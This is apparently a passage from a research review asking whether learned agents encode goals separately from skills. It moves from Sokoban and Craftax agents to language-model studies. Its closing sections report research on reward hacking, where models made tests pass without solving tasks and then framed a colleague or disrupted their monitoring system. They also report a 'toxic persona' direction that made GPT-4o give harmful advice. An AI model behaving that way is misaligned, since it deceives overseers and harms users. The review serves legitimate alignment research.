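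Walls produce negative activations. When a chain reaches a wall, the same weights that extended the chain carry the negative activation back along it and erase its last few squares, which lets an alternative route develop. In one level, the researchers changed the negative activations at a wall to positive ones, and the network planned a path through the wall.

If two possible routes require different pushes from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger activation soon eliminates the weaker one. When the researchers removed the weights connecting these channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

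Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks they trained independently. They cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another, or why a small and apparently irrelevant change to a level sometimes changes the plan.

### What plays the part of the goal

The network's planning method has no obvious component that scores finished plans. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) looked for a representation of each plan's value and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

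Taufeeque and colleagues make a stronger claim in their 2025 paper, where they liken the strength of the path activations to a learned value function, because targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the network selects the path with the stronger activation. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser with its own learned objective.

Whether that label fits depends on how explicit the objective has to be. Activation strength helps decide between routes, but the activation that rates a push also represents the plan to make it. So unlike Belrose and Pope's hospital planner, the network has no separate rating to swap.

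The agent's preference for short routes may not come from rating long routes lower, even though training penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route. They started the network with both routes already represented in its activations, except for the last two squares of each. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one.

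The agent usually takes the shorter route because a shorter path connects sooner. The weights that extend paths produce this preference, and they are also the agent's skill at finding a path. There is no separate number an engineer could change to make the agent favour long routes. So at least one part of what training rewarded, the preference for short routes, is not separate from the skill.

The preference for getting boxes onto targets looks easier to isolate, though an engineer would probably have to change several sets of weights together to alter it. Backward chains start at targets because certain weights respond to a target's colour, and changing those weights might make the chains start somewhere else. But the picture feeds into all three layers, and information about targets also stops chains from running past them.

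Eight other channels mostly mark the positions of targets. They belong to a group of 37 non-path channels. Erasing what these 37 channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 10.5%, compared with 57.6% for the path channels. The agent may still need a record of the targets, because the ablation removed only information carried over from the previous step, and the network can find the targets again in the next picture.

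The critic is not a good candidate for where the goal is encoded either. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably estimates future reward by counting the squares on the planned path. If so, the critic depends on the plan and does not guide it.

### Editing a plan, a target or a purpose

An experimenter could try to change a step of the agent's plan, change which square counts as a target, or change what the agent tries to do with boxes. Only the last would change the agent's standing goal.

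Researchers can already change steps of the plan reliably. Taufeeque and colleagues redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases by editing the box channels directly. But an agent that pushes a box around the other side of a wall is still trying to get the box onto a target. Bush and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level, so in every successful case the agent kept its goal.

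Nobody appears to have changed which square counts as a target by editing the network. The closest attempt used a probe for the target that will receive the next box. Taufeeque and colleagues report in the 2024 paper that editing the activations with this probe changed the agent's behaviour as intended only 4.6% of the time on average, and 13.2% in the best case. Even a successful edit would change only the order in which the agent fills the targets, since it has to fill all four.

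The network may still record its next target despite this failure. The probe was poor, with an F1 score of 54.3, and editing with a probe can work less well than editing the channels directly. For the agent's own movements, editing with a probe worked in 20.7% of cases and editing the channels worked in 53.2%. The next target may instead be wherever the strongest chain leads, with the network not storing it anywhere else. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which the agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, which is easier to explain if nothing in the network reliably assigns each box its own target.

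A more direct experiment would erase a real target from the eight target channels and write in a false one. This might fail because the real target would still be in the picture, so chains would continue to start there. Painting a new target into the picture would presumably work, but it would change what the agent sees, not what it tries to do. If editing the target channels did work, one could still object, as with the edits to channel 55 in the cheese maze, that the experimenter had only changed the agent's belief about where something is.

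No one has changed what the agent tries to do with boxes, and this would be hard to do in Sokoban. Every level rewards the same outcome, so training gave the network no incentive to learn to pursue any other. Some of the agent's skills are also useful only for that outcome. For example, its habit of keeping boxes out of corners helps it move them onto targets but would get in the way if an engineer wanted boxes in corners, much as Stockfish's heuristics would hinder an engine that tried to collect pawns.

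The reverse experiment, changing the skill while keeping the goal, has partly worked. The original network fails on zig-zag levels larger than 15 × 15 squares because its chains fade over long distances. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and update its memory by 1.2, and the network then solved such levels up to 25 × 25. This is weak evidence that the goal is separate from the skill, because the network had no second goal that it could have switched to.

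A game with several possible rewards would make a better test. MiniPacman, a simplified Pac-Man that Guez and colleagues also used, has a published version with five reward schemes. Bush and colleagues report evidence that an agent of the same design plans in MiniPacman too. Researchers could train a network under one scheme, then under another, and check whether the weights that extend paths stay the same while those that start them change. Craftax also offers many goals, but a study of an agent trained on it found no long-range planning, which this test requires.

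### The search for newer results

A search of preprints posted since October 2025 found no study that retargets a learned planner. The search did not cover news sites or forums, where some work on this question has appeared, so one may exist.

*HRM-Agent* (2025) describes an agent with a recurrent memory that navigates mazes in which doors can close and block the shortest path. Its memory settles towards a stable state in a way that suggests it holds a path to the destination, and the agent seems able to reuse earlier computation. This is some evidence that learned planning is not limited to Sokoban, though it is weaker than evidence from editing the memory and observing how the agent's behaviour changes.

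*Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) changes a planner's target, but that planner was designed by hand rather than learned. It uses a learned model to predict where actions lead and searches for actions that bring it close to a given target. With a nearer target in place of the final one, two rounds of search beat 30 rounds aimed at the final target on every task. The target was easy to replace because the search takes it as an input. To change the target in the Sokoban network, an engineer would first have to find everything that makes a target square the place where a path should end.

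## Weight experiments by fine-tuning and grafting

Most of the edits described so far changed an agent's activations, which changed its current target or route. A standing goal is in the weights, so changing it permanently requires editing them. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with an agent that plays the survival game Craftax.

### Probing for the agent's next goal

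Craftax is a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The agent must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and craft tools, and it earns reward the first time it completes each of a series of achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author chose Craftax because it has no single final goal and because the same skills, such as fighting and navigation, serve many tasks. The author hoped that an agent trained on it would learn a form of long-range reasoning that could be aimed at different goals.

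The agent is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with about 5 million weights. It receives a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of a picture and has access to a store of past observations. It trained with PPO for 1 billion steps.

The author first looked for the agent's current target in its activations, using linear probes to predict four things:

- the next achievement the agent would complete
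- the next type of item it would gather
- the next item it would craft
- the next square it would interact with

The probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were about as accurate. Using the probes' vectors as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The author concludes that the agent does not seem to represent explicit goals in its activations, but the probe results alone don't establish this. As the author notes, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make clear what it should do next, so a probe on the observation would do well whether or not the network also computed a target. A harder test would use only moments when the observation leaves the choice open, such as when a cow and a tree are equally near and the agent could use both.

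The failed steering is better evidence but also inconclusive. In the Sokoban agent, editing with a probe's vector changed its movements less than half as often as editing the right channels directly.

### Copying weights from a fine-tuned agent

The second approach was to look for "goal weights" by grafting, the method Panigrahi and colleagues had used to find where a language model stored newly learned skills.

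The author first fine-tuned the trained agent for another 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, with a new reward and a heavy penalty on changes to the weights. The author then ranked the weights by how far they had moved, copied the top fraction into the original agent, and measured how much of the new reward the modified agent earned over 1,000 episodes.

There were 12 new rewards, each for one kind of action.

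| Type of reward | Versions | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Cows, snails, zombies, skeletons | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Crafting | Torches, arrows | Wood, a crafting table, and coal or stone |
| Gathering | Wood, stone, coal, iron | Nothing for wood, a pickaxe for the others |
| Placing stone | On water, on lava | Stone, and a way to the water or lava |

*Searching for Goals*, the project page for the same study, reports that copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the network, was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned one.

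The author also compared the sets of weights that changed most. Fine-tuning on similar rewards tended to change some of the same weights, and the overlap was especially large between the rewards for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons. When the author repeated the fine-tuning five times with the same reward but different random seeds for the game, a substantial share of the most-changed weights was the same in all five runs.

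The last test copied the weights for two rewards into one agent, averaging the values of any weight that was in both sets. The agent then mostly pursued both goals and kept much of the improvement that each set produced alone.

These results are close to what one would expect if the agent encoded its standing goals separately. The sets of weights are small, overlap partly between runs, and can be combined. But an agent could pass all three tests for other reasons.

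### Stronger reflexes or a place for goals

The author suggests that the weights may evaluate how attractive actions are for a particular goal, in which case grafting strengthens that evaluation. But the author doubts that this evaluation involves long-range planning, and compares it to a shard that becomes active under certain conditions. For instance, fine-tuning the agent to gather coal may only strengthen heuristics that were already useful for that task. The author concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes".

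On this reading, the agent has different weights for different goals, rather than a common set into which an engineer could write any goal. An engineer can strengthen the weights that training has already produced. The rewards used make this hard to rule out. Ten of the 12 are for things the agent was already rewarded for doing once, and the author chose the other two because placing stone on water or lava helps the agent get around. None required the agent to pursue something it had never had a reason to do. A reward for standing next to trees without cutting them down would better test whether the weights can hold a new goal.

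The result of grafting in two goals is also ambiguous. If the agent had a slot that held one goal at a time, both sets of weights would alter that slot, and averaging them would probably spoil both goals, so the result counts against such a slot. But it fits equally well with a list of values, like w in the successor-feature example, where one number sets the worth of cows and another the worth of wood, or with a collection of reflexes, since an agent can have a strong reflex to attack cows and another to chop trees. The agent can also easily pursue both goals in one episode of Craftax, so grafting in two goals that conflict, such as approaching water and staying away from it, would show more about how the agent settles between them.

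The evidence that these are reflexes comes mainly from the failed probes, because the grafts don't show how the agent gets to a cow. Earning the torch reward takes several steps, so an agent that makes many torches must be able to combine gathering and crafting. But it had already learned to do so in its original training, and a chain of reflexes might be enough to produce that behavior.

### What the penalty contributes

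The small number of changed weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because the author's penalty on the absolute size of each change favours changing few weights. Suppose moving one weight by a unit adds 2 points to the agent's return, and moving another by a unit adds 1. The lowest-penalty way to gain 2 points is to move the first weight by one unit and leave the second alone. If the penalty applied to the square of each change instead, the lowest-penalty solution would move the first weight by 0.8 and the second by 0.4. A penalty on absolute changes therefore concentrates the change in a few effective weights, even where spreading it over many would also work.

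This probably also explains why ranking the weights by movement worked so well, even though Panigrahi and colleagues found that it made a poor mask at small sizes. If the penalty left most weights almost unchanged, copying the 1% of weights that moved most copies nearly everything that fine-tuning changed. The grafts show that a small change is enough to alter what the agent pursues, but not that the original training stored the goal in those weights.

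A small graft can work without a penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues needed one when they fine-tuned a language model on a single task with AdamW, but not when they used a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent. They also needed no penalty with AdamW when they fine-tuned the model on several tasks at once. They speculate that having to do well on all the tasks encourages a network to keep them separate. Fine-tuning a Craftax agent without a penalty on several rewards, with input that lets it tell which reward applies, would show whether the same is true of goals.

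A small set of weights may also be sufficient even if other sets would work equally well. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov, 2026) reports that training a random 1% of a language model's weights can match training all of them. Someone could run the same check in Craftax by fine-tuning only 50,000 randomly chosen weights. If the agent learned to hunt cows just as well, the location of the grafted weights would be weak evidence of where the agent encodes its goal.

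The overlap between the five runs is some evidence that the location matters, since five random sets of 25,000 weights would have practically no weights in common. But the evidence is weak, because all five runs started from the same network, and some of its weights may affect the agent's actions so strongly that they change whatever the new reward is. Comparing five runs on one reward with five runs on five different rewards would be more informative. Weights that changed only in the first group would be better candidates for goal weights.

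### A new goal or a new skill

Even if the location matters, the copied weights may contain a skill, because the author measured only how much of the new reward the agent earned.

The author suggests that the sets of weights for hunting zombies and skeletons overlap because both tasks call for similar abilities in exploration, survival and combat. If so, the shared weights relate to those abilities, and grafting them copies more than a preference. The overlap might instead reflect a shared preference for approaching monsters, but nothing in the results favours this explanation over the author's.

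Panigrahi and colleagues' results for language models add to the doubt, because they closely resemble the Craftax results but concern skills. Similar tasks, such as two that both involve judging the sentiment of reviews, shared more weights. Copying the weights for a group of tasks preserved about 70% of the improvement on those tasks, and ten more training steps raised this to about 80%. So the ability to combine grafts does not distinguish goals from skills.

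However, a graft does not contain a complete skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues kept one region of the fine-tuned model and set all other weights to zero, the model failed, even when the region made up 90% of the network. A graft of a few thousand weights worked only when the other weights kept their values from before fine-tuning. In Craftax, too, 500 weights could hardly contain everything an agent needs to find and kill a cow, so they must rely on skills elsewhere in the network.

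*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found something similar in small, controlled settings. Fine-tuning rarely changed a model's underlying capabilities. It usually added a minimal transformation, called a wrapper, on top of them, and capabilities that seemed lost returned after a few steps of further training on a task that needed them. This makes it more plausible that the Craftax agent kept its old skills and used them for a new purpose. But if fine-tuning generally produces small wrappers, we should expect a small change from fine-tuning on almost anything, including a new skill.

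A researcher could measure the grafted agent's preference by placing it midway between a cow and a tree and recording which way it goes first. They could measure its skill by starting it next to a cow and counting how many steps it takes to kill the cow. If the graft changed the agent's first choice but not its speed at killing the cow, the copied weights would look much more like a goal.

### The missing control

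The more direct control is to change the skill the agent needs but keep rewarding the usual achievements. A researcher would fine-tune the same trained agent in a game with altered rules. Monsters might move in a different pattern, for example, or arrows might fly more slowly. The length of the fine-tuning, the penalty and the method of ranking weights would stay as they were in the runs with new rewards. The researcher could then compare the two sets of changed weights.

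| Comparison | If goals and skills are separate | If they are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed by new rewards and by new rules | Little overlap | About as much overlap as between two new rewards |
| Layers in which the changes occur | Different for rewards and rules | Similar for both |
| Agent with both sets grafted in | Pursues the new goal competently under the new rules | Pursues the new goal with habits that suit the old rules |

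The last comparison is the most useful because the agent would never have trained on the new goal and the new rules together. If it hunted cows well under rules it had encountered only while pursuing other goals, the weights for the goal would have to work with a skill that had changed independently.

The rule changes should not also change what is worth pursuing. If crafting tables suddenly required twice as much wood, for example, the agent should gather more wood. If the actions for left and right were swapped, a network could adapt by exchanging two groups of weights in its last layer, so the change in weights might be small and easy to locate without revealing anything about skills in general. The new rules should also be about as hard to adapt to as the new rewards, since a harder change will probably move more weights.

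A few searches of preprints found no study that has run this control, but suitable tasks exist. *Hypernetworks for Zero-shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents to control simulated bodies while varying the reward, the physics or both. In one task, the desired spinning speed of a finger ranged from −15 to +15 with the finger's length fixed, and in another the length ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 with the speed fixed. To use these tasks as a control, researchers would need to fine-tune every version from the same trained agent, because weights in separately trained networks don't correspond.

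Research on image classifiers gives some reason to expect a difference between the two sets. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) found that the best layers to fine-tune depend on what has changed. When the images were corrupted, tuning only the early layers could work better than tuning the whole network. Similarly, adapting to a new reward might require changing different layers than adapting to a new rule. Even so, the best layers to tune may not be the ones that stored the information that is now wrong.

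### Changing the goal with the early layers frozen

*Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022) comes close to half of the control, because only the reward changed and only some layers could adapt. The researchers trained agents to reach a particular square in a small maze. The agents saw a picture that showed their own position but not the goal's, so the network had to store the goal's position in its weights. The researchers then moved the goal, froze the early layers and trained new later layers. They compared this agent with one that learned the new goal from scratch.

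With a standard type of unit and no additional training tasks, the agent with frozen early layers did worse than the one that started from scratch. If those layers had contained only knowledge of the maze, they should have given the agent a head start. Instead, they had apparently adapted to the old goal in a way that interfered with the new one. This resembles the worry about Stockfish, whose heuristics suit one objective and would hinder another.

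But Wang and colleagues found that adding a suitable prediction task during training made the early layers of the standard network useful for new goals. A different type of unit, which allows only a few activations at once, made them useful with or without such a task. How far a network separates its goal from its knowledge of the maze therefore seems to depend on its design and training, and the answer may differ between agents.

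Reuse failed whenever the researchers replaced the later layers with a single weighted sum of the frozen activations. With successor features (ψ), a new goal requires only a new weighted sum, at least while the policy stays the same. The frozen layers evidently did not provide features as easy to reuse as ψ.

These networks estimate the value of each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, so they depend on the goal more directly than a policy trained with PPO does. An actor's early layers might be less closely tied to its goal. By contrast, *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018) describes an agent with separate modules for how the world works and for reward. When the reward changes, its designers can retrain only the reward module.

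### What trained networks share between goals

Another way to look for goal weights is to find which weights a network with several goals needs for each one. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) does this with two agents that receive their goal as an input. One collects objects of a given colour in a grid world, and the other steers a simulated underwater vehicle to a given species, such as a crab or an octopus.

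For each goal, the researchers kept the network's weights fixed and trained a mask that removed as many of them as possible while preserving the network's estimates of each action's value. They then compared the masks.

| | Grid world (%) | Underwater vehicle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82 | 33.37 |
| Remaining weights used for every goal | 96.84 | 98.23 |
| Remaining weights used for one goal only | 1.58 | 1.45 |
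| Share of these single-goal weights attached to the goal input | 81.25 | 85.46 |

The results fit a separate goal, with a large shared skill and a few weights that select the target, but the last row is weak evidence for one because it follows largely from the way the agent receives its goal. Each goal has its own input, which is 1 when that goal applies and 0 otherwise. When the target is an octopus, the weights from the crab input are multiplied by zero, so the mask can remove them without affecting the network's output. They would count as specific to crabs in almost any network that used its goal input. The single-goal weights elsewhere in the network are more informative, and they make up only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the weights that remained.

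The high level of sharing is harder to dismiss, but this evidence also has weaknesses. The masks removed fairly few weights, so some of the shared weights may contribute little to any goal. Liu and colleagues also report that the underwater agent learned a mediocre policy that performed about equally on all its tasks, so it is a poor example of an agent that pursues different goals skilfully.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), an earlier study with a similar method, found much less sharing. The researchers trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. An efficient network would use the same weights for both, since the operation is the same. A simple feedforward network instead learned addition separately for each pair. When the researchers identified and removed the weights needed for the first pair,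 the network got only 20% of answers right on that pair but still got 94% right on the second.

In another experiment, the networks used the same inputs and outputs for both addition and multiplication, and an additional input selected the operation. The networks shared more weights near the input and output than in between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they require the same computation. This may explain why Liu and colleagues found so much sharing, since their agents use the same sensors and movements for every goal.

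It also suggests another explanation for the Craftax grafts. Cows and trees appear in different parts of the agent's symbolic input, so the network might have learned to approach cows with one set of weights and trees with a separate set, much as the other network learned addition twice. Each set would be small, and an engineer could strengthen both at once. But neither set would separate a goal from a skill, because each would contain its own way of approaching an object.

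Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse computations because they have to use the same weights to learn both how to transform information and where to send it. Standard networks have no built-in tendency to keep these apart. A replaceable goal depends on learning where to send information, since the network has to send different targets to the same route-finding process.

Encouraging a network to form modules also doesn't ensure that one of them will contain the goal. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, penalised long connections in small policy networks so that units that worked together ended up close together. One of their agents had to go to whichever of two keys its input specified. Its network divided into one module for moving left and right and another for moving up and down. Both modules continued to use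 the input that specified the key, however strong the penalty was.

When the researchers then disabled the up-down module in one of these networks, the agent made 95% fewer moves up or down. Among the up and down moves that ended an episode, the ratio of successes to failures fell from 37:1 to 9:1. When the researchers instead reversed the sign of every weight in the module, failures outnumbered successes by 103:1. A failure in this task presumably means reaching the wrong key, so the module seems to help determine which key the agent reaches as well as how it moves. Reversing this agent's choice of key without changing its input would probably require editing both modules.

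## Evidence from language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It becomes an agent when a program carries out the actions it writes and returns the results to it. The agents that walk to cheese or corners learned their goal from reward, whereas a language-model agent usually gets its current target from the prompt, the text it starts from. The same network can therefore look for a flight in one session and fix code in the next.

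A language-model agent resembles a goal-conditioned agent in that it receives its target as an input, in the prompt. It also has dispositions, which are lasting tendencies that come from training, such as cheating on a task it can't complete. A disposition may amount to a standing goal or may be only a habit. Because dispositions are in the weights and not the prompt, evidence about an agent's target is weak evidence about its dispositions, and vice versa.

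### A grid world described in text

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how a language-model agent represents its current target. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. They prompted the model with a text drawing of a grid, with letters marking the agent and the goal, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out reasoning before each move. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time in 7 × 7 grids and 79% of the time in 15 × 15 grids.

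Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. This resembles the Heist agent's attraction to keys it didn't need. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with goals.

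The prompt could also be responsible. It explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. An agent that applied this advice too broadly would behave the same way even if it had no lasting attraction to keys. Repeating the runs without the advice would help show which explanation is right.

### Reading the map, the distance and the plan

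Arghal and colleagues trained probes on activations from just before the model's reasoning and just after it.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Number of steps to the goal | Off by 3.2 steps on average | Off by 2.7 |
| The next move | 40% correct | 54% correct |
| All of the next four moves | 13% correct | 9% correct |
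| All of the next five moves | 6% correct | 3% correct |

The researchers infer that the activations represent the general layout before the model reasons and concentrate on the next move afterwards.

The map is coarse. The probe usually marked several squares as the goal, and these were on average 0.8 steps from the real goal in the smallest grids and 2.3 steps in the largest. The probe was a small neural network with at least about 3 million weights, and a linear probe got only 39% of squares right. A probe of that size can do much computation itself, so the agent's network may not represent the map in the form the probe produces.

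The evidence for a plan of several moves is weaker than the table suggests. Random guessing would get all four moves right only 0.4% of the time, but this is an easy baseline to beat. If the agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time, a decoder that got the first move right in 40% of cases and predicted the same move for the other three would get all four right in about 14%. The result before reasoning therefore doesn't require the network to represent anything beyond the next move.

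However, the probes may miss much of what the network represents. Arghal and colleagues note that the model has nearly always chosen a move by the end of its reasoning, yet their decoder recovered that move only 54% of the time. Low accuracy on later moves is therefore poor evidence that the network has no plan.

The probes also can't distinguish the current target from the map, because the prompt shows the goal's letter, just as the maze image shows the cheese. A better test would mark two squares on the map and change only the sentence that says which one to reach. If a probe's output changed with that sentence, the probe would be detecting the target.

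Another comparison in the study is more useful for distinguishing goals from skills. The researchers worked out which moves would be best if the decoded map were accurate. Among moves that were wrong in the real grid, 88% were right on the decoded map in grids with few walls, and 37% in dense mazes. They conclude that many mistakes come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of the agreement is probably chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid.

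Arghal and colleagues read activations but didn't edit them, and they leave the question of cause to future work. Their evidence is therefore weaker than that from the maze experiments, where editing channel 55 redirected the agent. Changing a language-model agent's prompt easily redirects it, but this doesn't show whether the network stores the target in one place after reading the prompt.

### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

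Evidence about standing dispositions has to come from the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published language models before and after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

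When the researchers trained the same model twice with different random seeds, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. In another experiment, they repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8% for the model trained with all its weights free to change.

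These results resemble the Craftax grafts, except that the language models were trained without a penalty that favours changing few weights. However, later work found that the small number of changed weights depends heavily on how computers store them.

Language models usually run on weights stored in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The training program typically keeps a more precise copy in float32 and rounds it before each use. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that rounding erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. At the learning rate they use, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the change would show only after roughly 26 steps in the same direction.

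In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a model with 30 billion weights. The table gives the share of weights that changed in a training step, for each format used to compare them.

| Format | Weights that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5 |
| float16 | 2.4 |
| bfloat16 | 0.6 |
| 8-bit | 0.07 |

The bfloat16 figure was between 0.6% and 0.7% in all five kinds of reinforcement learning tested, including one that trains the model to act as an agent. So nearly every weight changes at each step, and the number format determines how many of the changes are visible.

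Small changes to a weight can add up over a whole run, so the rounding at each step isn't enough to tell how many weights differ at the end. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) therefore repeated their training entirely in float32. The models performed just as well, and the changes were no longer confined to a minority of the weights.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accept that rounding exaggerates how many weights stay unchanged, but doubt that it is the full explanation. With a comparison designed for bfloat16, they found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning. They also compared five models that other groups had trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In one block of layers, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected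 by chance. They argue that the structure of the original network steers the changes towards certain regions, whatever the training data.

These explanations are compatible. Rounding is less likely to erase a change of a given size in a small weight than in a large one, so two runs from the same model would tend to show changes in the same small weights even if both runs had changed every weight. Under either explanation, the location of the visible changes depends more on the starting model than on what was rewarded, so it is a poor guide to where a model encodes its goals.

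### Skills, preferences and the same weights

These studies mostly rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems or working code. The prompt already stated the problem, and training made the model better at solving it. These runs are therefore closer to training a new skill under an old goal than to changing a goal. They supply part of the control that the Craftax study lacked, and they show that training a skill can change only a small set of weights.

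Reward may not be necessary for this effect either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left 91% of a model's weights unchanged when the examples were correct answers the model had produced itself. When they trained models to prefer some answers over others, using examples unlike what the models would write, only about 7% of the weights stayed the same. They conclude that how many weights change depends mainly on how closely the training data resemble the model's own output.

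One of their comparisons comes closer to comparing preferences with skills. They trained one copy of a model on a general collection of preferred and rejected answers, and another copy, with the same algorithm, on solutions to mathematics problems. Of the weights that changed in the mathematics run, 67.1% also changed in the preference run, 1.8 times the overlap expected by chance. For two runs on the same data with different seeds, the overlap was 1.6 times chance. Training on preferences and training on mathematics therefore did not change separate sets of weights.

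This is slight evidence against preferences being stored in a separate place. But learning to write preferred answers also takes skill, and rounding hides most of the changes in both runs. A fairer comparison would use the float32 copies and measure how far and in which direction each weight moved.

### Why old abilities survive

If reinforcement learning changed only a model's goals, the model should keep its other abilities, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that it largely does. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions or using software tools. Reinforcement learning improved the model's performance on the new task, while its scores on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming stayed nearly the same. Supervised fine-tuning brought similar improvements but lowered those scores substantially.

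Shenfeld and colleagues found that how much a model forgets its old abilities depends on how far training moves its answers on the new task from its original ones, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less because the model learns from answers it was already likely to give. Less forgetting therefore doesn't mean that the model stores the new behaviour separately from the old abilities.

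The researchers tested this explanation in a small network that classifies images. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights moved. When they chose the supervised training examples to minimize the divergence, the network forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

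An agent can keep its skills through a change of reward simply because its behaviour changed little. A stronger test of separate encoding would require a large change in behaviour, such as reversing which outcomes the agent pursues, and then check whether its skills survived.

### When one disposition spreads to others

Reward hacking means collecting reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that language models that learned to do this on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment. It suggests that the reward changed something more general than the models' coding tricks, which could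 be a standing goal.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In some runs, they described the possible hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented documents describing the hacks. They also trained control models in the same way but with the hacks disabled.

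All four models learned to hack in most of the runs with prompts, and two of them did with documents alone. But hacking did not reliably lead to other misbehaviour. With documents alone, one 32-billion-parameter model became clearly more misaligned than its control. The increase in a 7-billion-parameter model was less certain, because its control had also become more misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompts, the largest model became less misaligned.

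The misbehaviour also varied across tests. In one run, the 7-billion-weight model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but disrupted the system that monitored it in only 4%, and it gave misaligned answers to one set of general questions 2.5% of the time. If training had replaced a single goal, such as helping people, with a harmful one, misbehaviour would probably have increased more broadly. The pattern fits shard theory better, but this is only suggestive, because some tests may provoke misbehaviour more easily than others in any model.

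Two of the models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. The Anthropic study had not found this effect. In these two models, some of the misaligned disposition therefore came from the text rather than the reward.

Golechha and colleagues' results are evidence that a disposition can spread. They don't show whether the models' skills stayed intact when it did, because the paper reports rates of hacking and misbehaviour but not general ability.

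### A direction that changes broad behaviour

If a disposition affects answers on many subjects, it may be possible to control it from one place inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a place in OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on wrong advice about a single subject, such as car maintenance. It then gave harmful advice on other subjects. For example, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

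The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations and used it to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million latents, they picked the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour, and called the most effective one the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original model's activations made the model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

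The persona direction had a more general effect than the cheese vector had in the maze, since it worked both when added and when subtracted, on questions about many subjects and in several fine-tuned models. Changing w in the successor-feature example had a similarly general effect. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work, including *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* by Soligo and colleagues (2025), as evidence that a few directions can account for broad changes in behaviour.

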